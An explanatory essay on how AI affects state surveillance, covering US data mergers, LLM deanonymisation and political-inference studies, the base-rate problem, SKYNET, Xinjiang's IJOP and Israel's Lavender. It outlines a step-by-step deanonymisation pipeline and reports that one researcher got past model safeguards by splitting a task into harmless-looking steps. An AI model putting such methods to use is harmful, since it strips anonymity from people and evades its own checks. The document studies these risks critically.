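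The largest recent mergers involve civilian records. In March 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to break down "information silos" and share unclassified data across the government. A separate elections order that month led to an overhaul of SAVE, a system from the 1980s that officials used to check whether immigrants qualified for public benefits. The Department of Homeland Security connected it to Social Security records, which cover most Americans, and let states upload whole voter rolls to look for non-citizens. Texas Public Radio's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026) reported that states ran tens of millions of voter records through it.

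The administration also created a central "data lake" at US Citizenship and Immigration Services, the agency that runs SAVE. According to Reichmann's *SupCo greenlights national citizenship database ahead of midterms*, it includes Social Security numbers, biometric data, and tax, employment and medical records. The data lake combines records that may concern immigrants, but it also holds the Social Security numbers of millions of Americans. It is the closest publicly known project to the single file that critics fear.

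According to News From The States, an independent investigation found that 25 percent of the people SAVE flagged as possible non-citizens in Travis County, Texas, had already proved their citizenship, and the government did not contest this in court. The error rate could be higher, since some of the others may be citizens whom nobody had asked for proof. The League of Women Voters, which is suing over the system, attributes such errors to Social Security records that officials do not consistently update when immigrants become citizens. Better matching would not prevent errors of this kind, because the record belongs to the right person but is out of date.

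The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) matched records carelessly when it shared taxpayer information with ICE. In July 2025 it began processing a list of up to 1.28 million people whose addresses ICE wanted. The law required ICE to supply an address for each taxpayer it asked about. But according to The Straits Times' *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules*, the IRS accepted any five- or nine-digit number in the address field, even one that was not a real ZIP code. An invented number does not help distinguish two people with the same name. The IRS handed over 47,289 records before a judge stopped it.

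The Justice Department demanded complete voter rolls from the states to compare them with citizenship databases. It gave the rolls it obtained to Homeland Security Investigations, a branch of ICE, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Trump pressed states for info on millions of voters in the midterms* (2026).

Courts have treated the three projects differently:

| Project | Records it joins | Position in mid-October 2026 |
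|---|---|---|
| Expanded SAVE | Immigration and Social Security records, and voter rolls that states upload | A district judge ruled it unlawful in June. The Supreme Court suspended her ruling on 25 September, and the lawsuit continues |
| Tax and immigration exchange | Taxpayers' addresses and ICE's list | Blocked. An appeals court upheld the injunction on 8 September |
| Justice Department voter check | Voter rolls from the states and federal citizenship databases | The same district judge struck it down on 9 October. The department is reviewing the ruling |

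For now, a state may upload its own voter roll to SAVE, but the Justice Department may not use SAVE to check the rolls it has collected. A federal judge ruled in June that the SAVE overhaul broke three laws, including the Privacy Act, according to OPB's *A federal judge finds a Trump data system to verify voters is unlawful* (2026). The Supreme Court's majority thought the government would probably win, relying on a 1996 statute that lets the department request such information. The three dissenters objected that the court had interpreted that law without full briefing or argument.

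### How far AI weakens the limits

These mergers are real, but nobody has published evidence that intercepted messages, purchased location histories and tax returns sit together in one searchable system. The NSA and the FBI still search separate holdings under Section 702. ICE had to send the IRS a list of names and wait, and it got addresses for fewer than 4 percent of them. Only 18 states fully cooperated with the Justice Department's demand for voter files, according to CBS News' *Judge strikes down DOJ's policy of reviewing state voter rolls*, and the department has lost at least 23 suits against other states. A contract with Palantir does not show which datasets an agency has loaded. Secrecy around military purchases means that more records may have been joined than the public knows about, but it is not evidence of a complete file.

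Agencies also have their own reasons to keep data separate. In 2003 the NSA joined Poindexter's test network while funding its own rival effort, and its director did not want to be seen supporting the programme.

AI weakens the limit set by human labour more than it weakens the others. Older platforms needed someone to sort material into categories such as names and phone numbers before they could match it. Just Security explains that a large language model can skip that step. The model can also sometimes identify a writer who gave no name, and it could review the middle group of uncertain pairs. If a clerk needs two minutes to compare the two Duartes, a million such pairs would take about 33,000 hours, or roughly 18 years of full-time work for one person. Software could compare them much faster, so an agency could check records it would once have left alone.

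Poor data is a harder limit to remove. A model might notice that 12 May and 5 December are the same digits in a different order, which the simple method missed. But it can't tell from an old Social Security record that a woman became a citizen last spring. It may also produce a convincing reason for a false match, and if the agency has stopped paying clerks to check matches, the error is likely to stay in the file.

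AI also doesn't give an agency the right to see another agency's records, though it may change what an agency does with that right. An AI agent with logins to several systems could put together Anna's file on request, without anyone building a central database. This would come close to Poindexter's goal of treating scattered databases as one. It would also be harder to challenge. The plaintiffs in the SAVE case argue partly that agencies merged people's data without the public notice the law requires, and it is less clear when an agency would have to give that notice for a file that exists only during a search.

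## What AI analysis adds, and how often it is wrong

Once an agency has compiled a file on Anna, somebody has to work out what it means. Older software could find every message containing her address or the word "missile", but an analyst still had to read the results. A large language model can read them too, which lets an agency ask about things that nobody wrote down, but it also makes mistakes that a search for an address can't.

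### Asking a question instead of searching for a word

Suppose Rui writes to Anna that the parcel from the north is late again and that their friend is losing patience. No sensible keyword search would flag this message. A model that had read the rest of Rui's mail might notice that he mentions parcels only after payments from a machine-tool firm. It might then suggest that "parcel" means missile parts, but Rui could be writing about an actual parcel.

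XKEYSCORE already let analysts search for people nobody had named, but they had to think of a pattern first, such as a German speaker in Pakistan. With a language model, they can ask a question in ordinary words. Just Security gives worrying examples, such as who in a dataset holds "unAmerican" views and who is likely to organise an anti-abortion rally. No law defines "unAmerican", so the answer would depend on associations the model learned in training, and the analyst might never find out what they were.

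### Inferring what people didn't say

Long before language models existed, researchers inferred private traits from harmless-looking data such as Facebook likes, browsing histories and music playlists, but they generally had to train a program on labelled examples first. Staab and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models could infer people's location, occupation and income from their online posts. Du and colleagues then built a system of four AI agents that extracted personal traits with 85 to 92 percent accuracy, according to *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026).

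Political views are a harder test, because people often keep them out of conversations about other things. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could tell Republicans from Democrats by what they wrote on subjects such as religion, science and music. The study used 3,511 members of a debating site who had stated their party, and about 2,000 Reddit users whose comments were well received in a Republican or a Democratic forum. It scored the models with F1, which combines the share of guesses that are right with the share of each party's members the model finds. Random guessing would score about 0.5 here, and a perfect model would score 1.

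OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.61 on Reddit users' non-political writing when it saw one text at a time, which isn't much better than guessing. The score rose to 0.80 when the researchers pooled each user's texts and kept only the guesses the model was most confident about. A hundred comments can reveal much more than one remark about a band. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so a current model would probably do better. However, people whose comments are well received in a party's forum may be easier to classify than the average voter.

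Other kinds of data reveal less. *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025) tested whether a model could work out people's traits from the adverts they saw online. Google's Gemini correctly guessed the party preference of 41.6 percent of users. This was clearly better than simple baselines such as always guessing the most popular party, but a file built on those guesses would list the wrong party for most people.

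### Naming the person behind a text

A model may also be able to identify the author of an anonymous text. Researchers measure its success by *precision*, the share of its identifications that are correct, and *recall*, the share of the people it could have identified that it names correctly. If a model names only one of 100 people and is right, it has 100 percent precision and 1 percent recall.

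In December 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, released 1,250 interviews about how people use AI at work, with some identifying details removed. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, examined the 125 interviews with scientists. A model picked out 24 that seemed to discuss published work, and an AI agent then searched the web for the publication. Li confirmed six matches. Some of the matched publications were dissertations, which have only one author and so identify the speaker. Each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes. Li got around the models' safeguards by splitting the job into steps that each looked harmless.

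Lermen and colleagues ran their own agent on 33 of the same scientists and believe it identified nine. Nobody outside Anthropic has a list of the interviewees, so the researchers also ran a test on people whose names they could check. They found 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. They removed the links and names and gave an agent a summary of each person's posts. It named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for most of the others.

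An agent that wanders the web is hard to study, so the team also built a fixed procedure. It starts from a known person's LinkedIn profile and looks for that person's account among about 89,000 Hacker News users:

1. A model condenses each person's posts or career history into a short profile.
2. Software converts every profile into a list of numbers, so that similar profiles get similar numbers, and selects the 100 accounts closest to the LinkedIn profile.
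3. A cheap model picks the likeliest of the 100, or none of them, and a stronger model checks the pair.
4. The stronger model gives a confidence score, and the researchers discard every match below a chosen threshold.

With the threshold set so that 99 percent of matches were right, this method found the accounts of 45.1 percent of 987 people. An older method, adapted from an attack on anonymous Netflix ratings, found 0.1 percent.

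The newest models can sometimes identify a text's author without searching. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave models a single text, with no web access and no list of candidates, and asked who wrote it. Their main test used 15,136 anonymous reviews that researchers wrote for a machine-learning conference in 2020. The conference never published the reviews or the reviewers' names, so the models can't have memorised the answers. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer 55 percent of the time. People seem to be much worse at this. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026), human researchers named a paper's author correctly 11 percent of the time and language models 42 percent.

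To run a larger test with known answers, Wen and Li (*AgentDoxx*, 2026) generated 822 artificial interviews based on real people's public biographies. They tried 15 combinations of models and settings. Two of the five best used models that anyone can download, so an agency could run them on its own computers without a company's permission.

| Study | Task | Sample | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
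| Li | Match a redacted interview to published work | 24 scientists | 25% | 6 of 7 top-confidence matches |
| Lermen and colleagues | Name a redacted interviewee | 33 scientists | 27% | 82% |
| Lermen and colleagues | Name a forum user by searching the web | 338 users | 67% | 90% |
| Lermen and colleagues | Find a known person's forum account | 987 people | 45% | 99% |
| Wen and Li | Name the subject of an artificial interview | 822 interviews | 47–48% for the five best setups | 89–97% for confident answers from six setups |
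| Desai and colleagues | Name a reviewer without searching | 15,136 reviews | 55% | Not given separately |
| Desai and colleagues | Give a Reddit user's name from one comment | Comments by 860 users | 31% | 87% for the more confident answers on all public texts |

Most of these people were easy targets. The Hacker News users weren't hiding, since they had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, and Wen and Li's subjects had all held public question sessions on Reddit. When Wen and Li examined all 1,250 of Anthropic's real interviews, they could verify only 43 matches, or 3.4 percent. They probably missed some, but that is still far below 48 percent. Success also depends on how familiar the model is with the writers. In the single-text experiment, Fable 5.2 identified the writers of 79 percent of comments in a forum for C++ programmers but only 13 percent in one about anthropology. An earlier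 Claude model was given 91 short stories by authors it didn't know and identified none of the authors.

Anna, who has never published anything, would be fairly safe from a model that knows only the public web. An agency might have more success because it could compare an anonymous post with ten years of her private mail, but none of these experiments tested that.

The results also cast doubt on one of the protections in minimisation. When the NSA writes "a US person" in place of Anna's name, it assumes that the rest of the report won't identify her. Wen and Li removed the names of people, places and organisations from a sample of interviews whose subjects models had already identified, and at least one model still identified the subject in 85.3 percent of them. Telling the models to protect privacy worked better, cutting their accuracy from 75.1 to 21.6 percent. But in 37 percent of the answers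 that withheld a name, the model had already found it during its search, which an inspector who checked only the answers would miss.

### The price of reading a billion messages

Models process text in *tokens*, which average about three-quarters of an English word. Suppose an agency holds a billion messages of 200 tokens each, or 200 billion tokens. At an assumed price of $0.10 per million tokens, which is at the low end of the market, a small model could process them all for $20,000. People spending ten seconds on each message would need about 2.8 million hours, or roughly 1,400 years of full-time work.

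That price covers only the reading, and a small model might well miss the point of Rui's parcel. Desai and colleagues give a late-2026 price for a stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. It cost them $27 per 1,000 documents, which averaged 751 words, including an explanation of each verdict. At that rate a billion messages would cost $27 million. The messages are shorter, so the real cost would be somewhat lower, but the explanations would still cost about as much. Hiring 1,400 human readers at $60,000 a year would cost $84 million. The strong model is cheaper than that, but not thousands of times cheaper. However, the readers would have only ten seconds per message, which is too short to write a reasoned explanation.

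An agency could combine the two models. If the small model read everything and passed on the most interesting 1 percent, the strong model would read ten million messages for $270,000, and the total would be $290,000. Lermen's procedure saves money in the same way.

Investigating people one at a time costs more. Lermen and colleagues paid between $1 and $4 for each profile their web-searching agent examined. At that price, investigating everyone in the United States would cost $330 million to $1.3 billion, but trying to unmask every member of a protest forum with 10,000 members would cost only $10,000 to $40,000. These are commercial prices, and an agency would also have to pay for collection, storage and its own secure computers. Even so, the cost of reading would no longer stop it from reading everything it had.

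### Why rare targets produce mostly false positives

Software that searches for rare targets can flag mostly innocent people even when its false-alarm rate is low, as in the Total Information Awareness example. Statisticians call this the *base-rate problem*. A hypothetical system reads the mail of all 330 million people in the United States to find 3,300 plotters, or one person in 100,000. It detects 99 percent of the plotters and wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of everyone else.

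- Plotters flagged: 99% of 3,300 = 3,267
- Innocent people flagged: 0.1% of 329,996,700 = about 330,000
- Precision: 3,267 ÷ 333,267 = about 1%

The agency could truthfully describe this system as 99.9 percent accurate, and yet 99 of every 100 people it flagged would be innocent. Finding the last 1 percent of plotters would hardly change the result. Only a much lower false-positive rate helps:

| Innocent people wrongly flagged | Number | Precision |
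|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 330,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 33,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3,300 | 50% |
| 1 in a million | 330 | 91% |

A second check can reduce the number of innocent people flagged, provided it makes different mistakes. If another model with the same error rate reviewed every flag independently, about 330 innocent people would remain. But Anna's letters to a suspected arms broker would probably mislead both models, since both would read the same letters.

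The de-anonymisation studies face the same problem, because most people an agency wants to trace won't be in whatever list it searches. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for this. If π is the share of people who really have a match in the list, then:

precision = π × T ÷ (π × T + π × W + (1 − π) × F)

Here T is how often the system finds the right match when there is one, W is how often it picks a wrong one instead, and F is how often it names somebody when no match exists. As π shrinks, F comes to account for most of the errors. They estimate that if only one person in 10,000 had a match, their method could still find 9 percent of the matchable people at 90 percent precision. That would require F to be about one in a million, but they tested only 5,000 people without a match. A single false match among those 5,000 would have cut the estimated precision to about 4 percent. The estimate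 therefore depends on the test having found no false matches, and a test that small can't distinguish a rate of one in a million from one in 10,000.

Common traits don't have this problem. About half the people in Lee's experiment belonged to each party, so a score of 0.80 means roughly four labels in five were right. The same technology is therefore much better at sorting citizens by their politics than at finding terrorists. An official who wanted to harass opponents might also care less about the wrong labels.

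### SKYNET

The NSA faced the base-rate problem years before language models. Its SKYNET programme looked for al-Qaeda's couriers among about 55 million phones in Pakistan, according to NSA slides from 2012 that The Intercept published in May 2015. Using only metadata, the software learned from a handful of known couriers how they travelled, whom they called and how often they switched phones or SIM cards. It then scored other phones by how closely they matched that pattern.

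The slides report a false-alarm rate of 0.18 percent for one version and 0.008 percent for an improved one, both at a setting that missed half the known couriers. Applied to all 55 million phones, those rates would flag about 99,000 and 4,400 innocent people. If 1,000 of the phones belonged to couriers, SKYNET would find 500. Couriers would then make up about 0.5 percent of the people flagged by the first version and 10 percent of those flagged by the second. A list that is 10 percent correct would be useful to an analyst looking for leads, but it would be a terrible basis for killing anyone.

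One slide shows a possible false positive. Among phones that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore, the one with the highest score probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. The slide labelled him a member of al-Qaeda, which he denied. Zaidan had interviewed Osama bin Laden, and a reporter who meets militants will travel and make calls much as their couriers do, so the NSA may have drawn the wrong conclusion from accurate measurements of his behaviour.

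Nobody has settled what the NSA did with the scores. In February 2016 Ars Technica suggested that SKYNET might have contributed to the deaths of thousands of innocent people in drone strikes. The statistician Patrick Ball told the site that the NSA had too few known couriers to train or test the software properly. Michael Hayden, a former head of the NSA and the CIA, had already fed such suspicions by saying that "we kill people based on metadata", which Just Security takes as an apparent reference to drone strikes. But the slides don't link the scores to any strike. A reply in the Guardian that month pointed out that a courier is more useful alive, because he can lead the agency to the people he works for. The criticism of the statistics is strong, but there is no direct evidence for the claim about thousands of deaths.

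### Confidence and human review

An agency could reduce false positives by using only the answers a model is most confident about. This worked well in some experiments. For the six best setups with web search, Wen and Li found that 18 to 45 percent of all the names were right, compared with 89 to 97 percent of the names the model marked as high-confidence. But this filtering would also discard some correct answers.

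The method fails when a model's confidence is unreliable. Just Security cites a study in which five language models overestimated their chance of being right by 20 to 60 percent. Newer results vary widely by model. Claude Fable 5.2 underestimated its accuracy in the single-text experiment, where its confidence on public texts averaged 17 percent and it was right 27 percent of the time. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a Chinese model, reported the highest confidence of the five models tested but named only 5 percent of the conference reviewers correctly.

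A model can also become unreliable when its tools change. When Wen and Li removed web search from an earlier DeepSeek model, it marked a larger share of its guesses as high-confidence, and the precision of its most confident answers fell from 99 to 55 percent. An agency running a model on an isolated network should therefore test it on that network. Testing whether a model can identify plotters may be nearly impossible, because so few known cases exist. The NSA had the same problem with couriers.

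Defenders of these systems reply that a flag is only a starting point and that a person makes the decision. Review can catch errors. Li rejected one of the seven matches the model had rated "very high", and Lermen's team found contradictions in two of eleven. A SKYNET score came with no evidence for a reviewer to check, but a language model can quote the email that led to its conclusion.

But those researchers had only a few cases and good reason to be careful. The imaginary search for plotters would produce 333,000 flags. Reviewing them at half an hour each would take about 83 years of full-time work, and a reviewer would typically clear 99 people before finding one plotter. A tired reviewer could start dismissing every flag, including those on real plotters, or accepting the software's flags without checking them.

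Psychologists call the second error *automation bias*, the tendency to treat a machine's output as correct unless something obviously contradicts it. Incentives can make it worse because, as Just Security points out, an analyst may expect more blame for ignoring a flag that turns out to be right than for acting on one that turns out to be wrong. Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, told Salon in 2026 that officials promise the software will be a "jumping-off point" but that it increasingly becomes "the judge, jury and executioner". The danger is plausible, but Guariglia offered no figures and neither he nor Just Security cites an experiment on intelligence analysts, so its size in this setting is unknown.

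Even a careful review intrudes on the privacy of the person flagged. To clear Anna, an analyst has to read her letters, which perhaps nobody would have opened without the flag.

### What is known about the agencies' own use

In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said the agency had produced its first intelligence report without human involvement, according to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026). He expects "AI co-workers" in all of its analytic platforms within two years. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms* reports that the agency tested 300 AI projects in a year, in areas such as data processing and translation, and that Ellis says people will keep making the important decisions. Neither account explains what the automated report was about, which model wrote it or whether anyone checked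 it for errors. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, has said the agency can't wait for a risk-free approach and has to "move fast," as DiMolfetta reports in *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI* (2026).

Most of what the public knows about the NSA's use of AI concerns hacking. In April 2026 Axios reported, citing two sources, that the agency was using Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model so good at breaking into computers that the company had limited it to about 40 organisations. *US' NSA Using Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it was unclear how the NSA was using the model, though other organisations with access mostly searched their own systems for weaknesses. The Financial Times later reported that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers inside the agency and that the NSA was using the model for offensive operations. The NSA would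 neither confirm nor deny this, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA*. Hacking is a way of collecting data, so this use could supply the rest of a surveillance system even if the model never read an intercepted message.

The NSA's access to Mythos has been uncertain. The Pentagon, which oversees the NSA, has been trying to drop Anthropic since a dispute over limits on surveillance and weapons. In June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered agencies to end contracts with companies that restrict how the government uses their AI, but it allowed waivers for pressing needs. Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* presents the NSA's use of Mythos as such a need. Later that month, parts of the agency lost access to a newer version, Mythos 5, after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts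 of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*).

The government has other suppliers. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced deals with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to put their AI on its classified networks. By August the NSA's deputy director wanted access to "all" AI models, as DiMolfetta reports in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). The agency also had a leading role in the government's voluntary programme for testing them.

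None of these reports describes a frontier model searching emails collected under Section 702 or purchased location data. The CIA's plans make it likely that models already read some intelligence material, since its analysts work almost entirely with such material. But the agencies have published no error rates for that work, so outsiders can't tell whether their systems' accuracy is closer to that of the best experiments or to SKYNET's.

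## When a machine's finding triggers action

A wrong finding about someone harms them mainly when an official or a program acts on it, for example by cancelling their passport or sending police to their home. How likely that is depends on how much the agency leaves to the software and whether anyone seriously checks the results.

### A scale of autonomy

*Autonomy* here means how much a system does without waiting for a person to decide. The table illustrates five levels with the example of a system that flags Anna as possibly helping Rui.

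| What the system does | Anna's case | What a reviewer can still catch | How review becomes a formality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers a question | An analyst asks who paid for Rui's flight, and the system names Anna | A misread email or a stranger's record in her file | The analyst copies the answer into a report without opening the sources |
| Proposes a target | It puts Anna on a list of possible arms brokers | An innocent explanation, such as a family tie | The list grows faster than the staff, and accepting a name takes less work than rejecting it |
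| Chooses what to collect next | It requests her bank records and her neighbours' phone data | An irrelevant or unlawful request, if the reviewer sees it in time | Staff approve requests in batches because each one looks minor |
| Acts unless someone objects | It will cancel her passport at midnight unless an officer stops it | Glaring errors, such as the wrong date of birth | The deadline passes while the officer is busy with other cases |
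| Acts alone | It cancels her passport and records a reason | Nothing beforehand, though complaints may later reveal a pattern | Inspectors read only the reasons that the system wrote |

The biggest change comes when the system no longer needs an officer's approval and acts unless an officer objects. If the software is set to cancel Anna's passport at midnight and a tired officer does nothing, she loses it, whereas the same inaction would have left her alone if approval were required.

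Software that chooses what to collect shapes everything a reviewer sees later, even though this role looks safer because it doesn't punish anyone. A system that has flagged Anna might request her calls to Rui and her bank transfers, but not the hospital rota that shows she was at work during a suspicious meeting. The reviewer will then find a fairly convincing case against her, because the system didn't search for evidence in her favour.

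Review can also fail without any change in the rules. Suppose ten officers review cases for eight hours a day. They have 48 minutes for each case if there are 100 a day, just under five minutes if there are 1,000, and 20 seconds if there are 14,400. An officer still approves every case, so the agency can truthfully claim that a person makes each decision. A system's place on the scale therefore depends on how people use it as well as on its design.

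### Flags and detention in Xinjiang

Police in Xinjiang, a region of northwest China with 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims, use a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP). The fullest account of how it directs officers is Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression*, published in 2019. Human Rights Watch obtained the police phone app and hired a security company to reverse-engineer it. Human Rights Watch could not log in or examine the central servers, so its evidence about what officers see is much firmer than its evidence about how the servers produce their findings.

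The platform draws on cameras, checkpoints and devices that record the identifiers of nearby phones and computers. It also receives data on electricity use, petrol stations and parcel deliveries. Officials add what they learn on home visits, including a person's blood type and the colour of their car. The platform files all of this under the person's national identity number. China therefore avoids much of the matching work that American agencies face, at least when people use their own documents and phones.

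The platform flags many legal, ordinary behaviours. It looks for people who use a phone registered to someone else, consume more electricity than normal, stay abroad "too long" or leave their registered area without police permission. Officers also check phones for any of 51 suspicious internet tools, including WhatsApp. Having a relative with a new phone number can be enough to prompt an investigation. Human Rights Watch found that many, and perhaps most, of these behaviours had no clear connection with terrorism, although the authorities present the system as a defence against it.

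None of this requires advanced AI. Much of the platform appears to run on simple rules, such as one that tells an officer to investigate if a car's driver is not its registered owner. It is unknown how much the central system also uses more complex methods.

When the platform flags someone, it sends an "investigative mission" to an officer's phone with the person's name, identity number and phone number. The officer questions the person or their relatives, may search their phone, and enters details such as bank accounts and contacts abroad. The officer then records whether the person seems suspicious and needs further investigation.

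On paper, an officer can clear someone. But the app scores officials on how well they complete their tasks and logs their location when they submit information. During the wider security campaign, the authorities also detained officials they considered disloyal, which made failure dangerous, especially for officials from ethnic minorities. An officer could get into serious trouble for clearing the wrong person but probably risked very little by confirming a false suspicion.

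The Autonomous Regional Party Committee Command's leaked *“Integrated Joint Operation Platform” Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017) shows what happened to the people flagged from 19 to 25 June 2017. That week, the platform gave local authorities in southern Xinjiang the names of 24,412 "suspicious persons".

| Outcome | People | Share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to "education and training" | 15,683 | 64% |
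| "Temporarily unable to be detained" | 5,508 | 23% |
| Put under preventative surveillance | 2,096 | 9% |
| Criminally detained | 706 | 3% |
| No outcome given | 419 | 2% |

The Party command gives no figure for how many people officers cleared. Its numbers are slightly inconsistent, since the totals for the four prefectures add up to 24,612. If officers cleared everyone whose outcome is missing, they cleared at most 619 people, or 2.5 percent. The phrase "temporarily unable to be detained" suggests that officials expected to detain people unless something prevented it.

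The platform selected people for officials to look at, but local officials still influenced what happened to them. Kashgar prefecture accounted for about two-thirds of the flags but none of the criminal detentions, while Hotan had 13 percent of the flags and 542 of the 706 detentions. Hotan sent 75 percent of its flagged people to "education and training", compared with 28 percent in Kizilsu. The people flagged may have differed between prefectures, but it seems more likely that officials treated similar flags differently.

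The Party command also lists problems that officers met when they checked the names. Some people had moved away, some phones were registered under false names, and some people were using the documents of the dead. A careful agency would trust its flags less after finding errors like these, but the command called people who were hard to check "risks within risks" and ordered officials to track them down. It also told officials to enter "unreliable people" into the platform and to treat people with several warning tags more harshly, so one unproven suspicion could make the next look stronger.

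The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published the bulletin in November 2019 as part of the China Cables, a set of leaked Chinese government documents. According to ICIJ, linguists and experts on Xinjiang were confident that the documents were authentic, and former detainees corroborated their contents. The Chinese embassy in London called them "pure fabrication" and described the centres as vocational schools that prevent terrorism. But the researcher Adrian Zenz points out in Inkyfada's *China Cables* (2019) that the documents include plans to lock "students" into their dormitories and keep them for at least a year.

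The police app provides some independent support, because Human Rights Watch obtained it almost two years before the leak. In one of its menus, officers select where they are collecting a person's data, and "political education camps" is one option. This links the platform to the camps but doesn't confirm the figures for June 2017. Both the app and the bulletin date from 2017, so neither shows how the platform works today.

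The platform comes closer to acting without an officer's judgement at its checkpoints. Some checkpoints receive its warnings in real time, and the threat level it assigns a person affects whether they may travel or enter public places.

### Lavender and the 20-second check

In Xinjiang, officers at least had to visit the people the platform named. Israeli intelligence officers have described a much shorter check before strikes in Gaza, during the war that followed the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. Six of them, all unnamed, spoke to Abraham (2024), in *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for the Israeli sister publications +972 and Local Call. They described this sequence:

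1. Lavender learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for the likelihood of being a militant.
2. The army chose a score above which a person became a potential target. At its peak, the system marked 37,000 people, about 1.6 percent of Gaza's population.
3. An officer spent about 20 seconds confirming that the person was male.
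4. Tracking software, including a program called "Where's Daddy?", sent an alert when the person entered his family's home.
5. The air force bombed the house, provided that the expected number of civilian deaths was within a limit. For a junior militant in the early weeks, sources put that limit at 15 or 20.

In earlier wars, officers had to cross-check the evidence on each person before authorising such a killing. The sources told Abraham that the army dropped that requirement for junior targets about two weeks into the war. Staff had checked a random sample of several hundred names and found that Lavender was right about a person's link to Hamas 90 percent of the time.

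If that rate held for all 37,000 people, about 3,700 of them had no such link. The true number of wrong targets could have been higher, because Hamas also governed Gaza and a link to it did not make someone a fighter. One source said that the training data had included civil defence workers. A senior officer, "B.", recalled that the army lowered the score threshold when targets ran short, and that a broader definition of a Hamas operative brought in police and civil defence staff. A sample taken at one threshold can't show how accurate the system is at a lower one.

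The 20-second check could catch a woman whom Lavender had marked by mistake, since the armed groups have no women in their ranks, but it could catch almost no men marked by mistake. According to B., most errors came from militants who had given their phones to a son, a brother or some other man, who would pass the check and remain a target.

Lack of time doesn't fully explain such a short check. B. did "dozens" a day, and even a hundred would take only about 33 minutes. He had other work, but he also said the officers stopped checking more closely because the system usually seemed right. Another source thought junior militants weren't worth an analyst's time. Commanders were also demanding more targets. One officer recalled adding about 1,200 people to the tracking software on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen.

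B. defended the method by saying he trusted a statistical process more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. This is a serious argument, because grief and anger can distort judgement. But people in the same state of mind chose the threshold and decided how many civilians they could kill, so the software did not take their feelings out of the decision.

### What the Israeli military disputes

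The Israeli military rejects this account. IDF (2024), a statement that the Israel Defense Forces updated in October 2026, describes Lavender as a general-purpose database that organises existing intelligence about members of armed groups. According to the statement, inclusion in the database can't be the only reason for treating someone as a target. An analyst has to identify the target, an authorised intelligence officer has to approve it, and a commander has to decide on the strike after weighing the expected civilian harm in that case.

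The two accounts could be partly compatible, since the statement mostly describes the rules and Abraham's sources describe what they did. An officer might have satisfied a rule requiring human review with a 20-second check. But the accounts contradict each other on whether the army allowed officers to accept Lavender's choices without looking at the evidence. The officers say it gave them general permission to do so, and the military says its rules forbid it.

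Some evidence doesn't depend on the six officers. In 2023 the head of data science and AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, gave a lecture about a tool that compared people with known militants and ranked the results. Human Rights Watch (2024) believes he was describing Lavender or another tool built on the same technology. A tool that ranks people by suspicion does more than organise a database, so the lecture makes the military's description hard to accept as complete. However, the lecturer insisted that people made the final decisions, and he didn't confirm the 20-second check.

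Human Rights Watch also confirmed that the military had a tool that did what "Where's Daddy?" reportedly did. It could not establish when or where the military had used any of these tools, or what other intelligence the officers had relied on. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from the British defence institute RUSI, accepts that nobody can fully judge the reports without access to the systems, but finds that the evidence points to an emphasis on speed over accuracy.

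Abraham's sources also disagree about the timing. They date the army's general approval of Lavender to about two weeks into the war, but one said that the mass bombing of junior militants took place only in the first week or two. Another said that some weeks later the tracking list grew to include everyone Lavender had marked. The figure of 37,000 is the number of people the system marked at its peak, not the number killed, and nobody has published a reliable count of the deaths that followed from its scores.

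According to a Washington Post report in the NZ Herald, the military claims that its tools have made targeting more accurate and reduced harm to civilians. Even if each strike harms fewer civilians, total deaths could rise if the tools let the military carry out many more strikes.

Later critics have focused on how meaningful the approvals were. A legal analysis by Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak, whom the German site netzpolitik.org interviewed for *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), found that Lavender breached the laws of war. In *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (2026), Ben Daniel argues that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. If the six officers are right about the review, this criticism is hard to answer. The military says the system at most proposes targets, but by the officers' description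 it came close to choosing them.

### How close AI agents are to running the whole loop

No public evidence shows a national surveillance system that an AI runs end to end, though secret programmes may have gone further. Such a system would have to read the incoming data, pick a suspect, collect more on that person, decide what to do, do it, and then use the results to start again. In Xinjiang and Gaza, people set the purposes and did much of the work, including the home visits and the bombing.

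Most parts of such a system already exist separately. The de-anonymisation experiments showed that AI agents can search for a person, compare records and explain their conclusions for a few dollars. Acting on those conclusions may not need advanced AI. Ordinary software can add a name to a border watch list or send a warning to a checkpoint, and the Chinese platform did roughly this in 2017 with simple rules.

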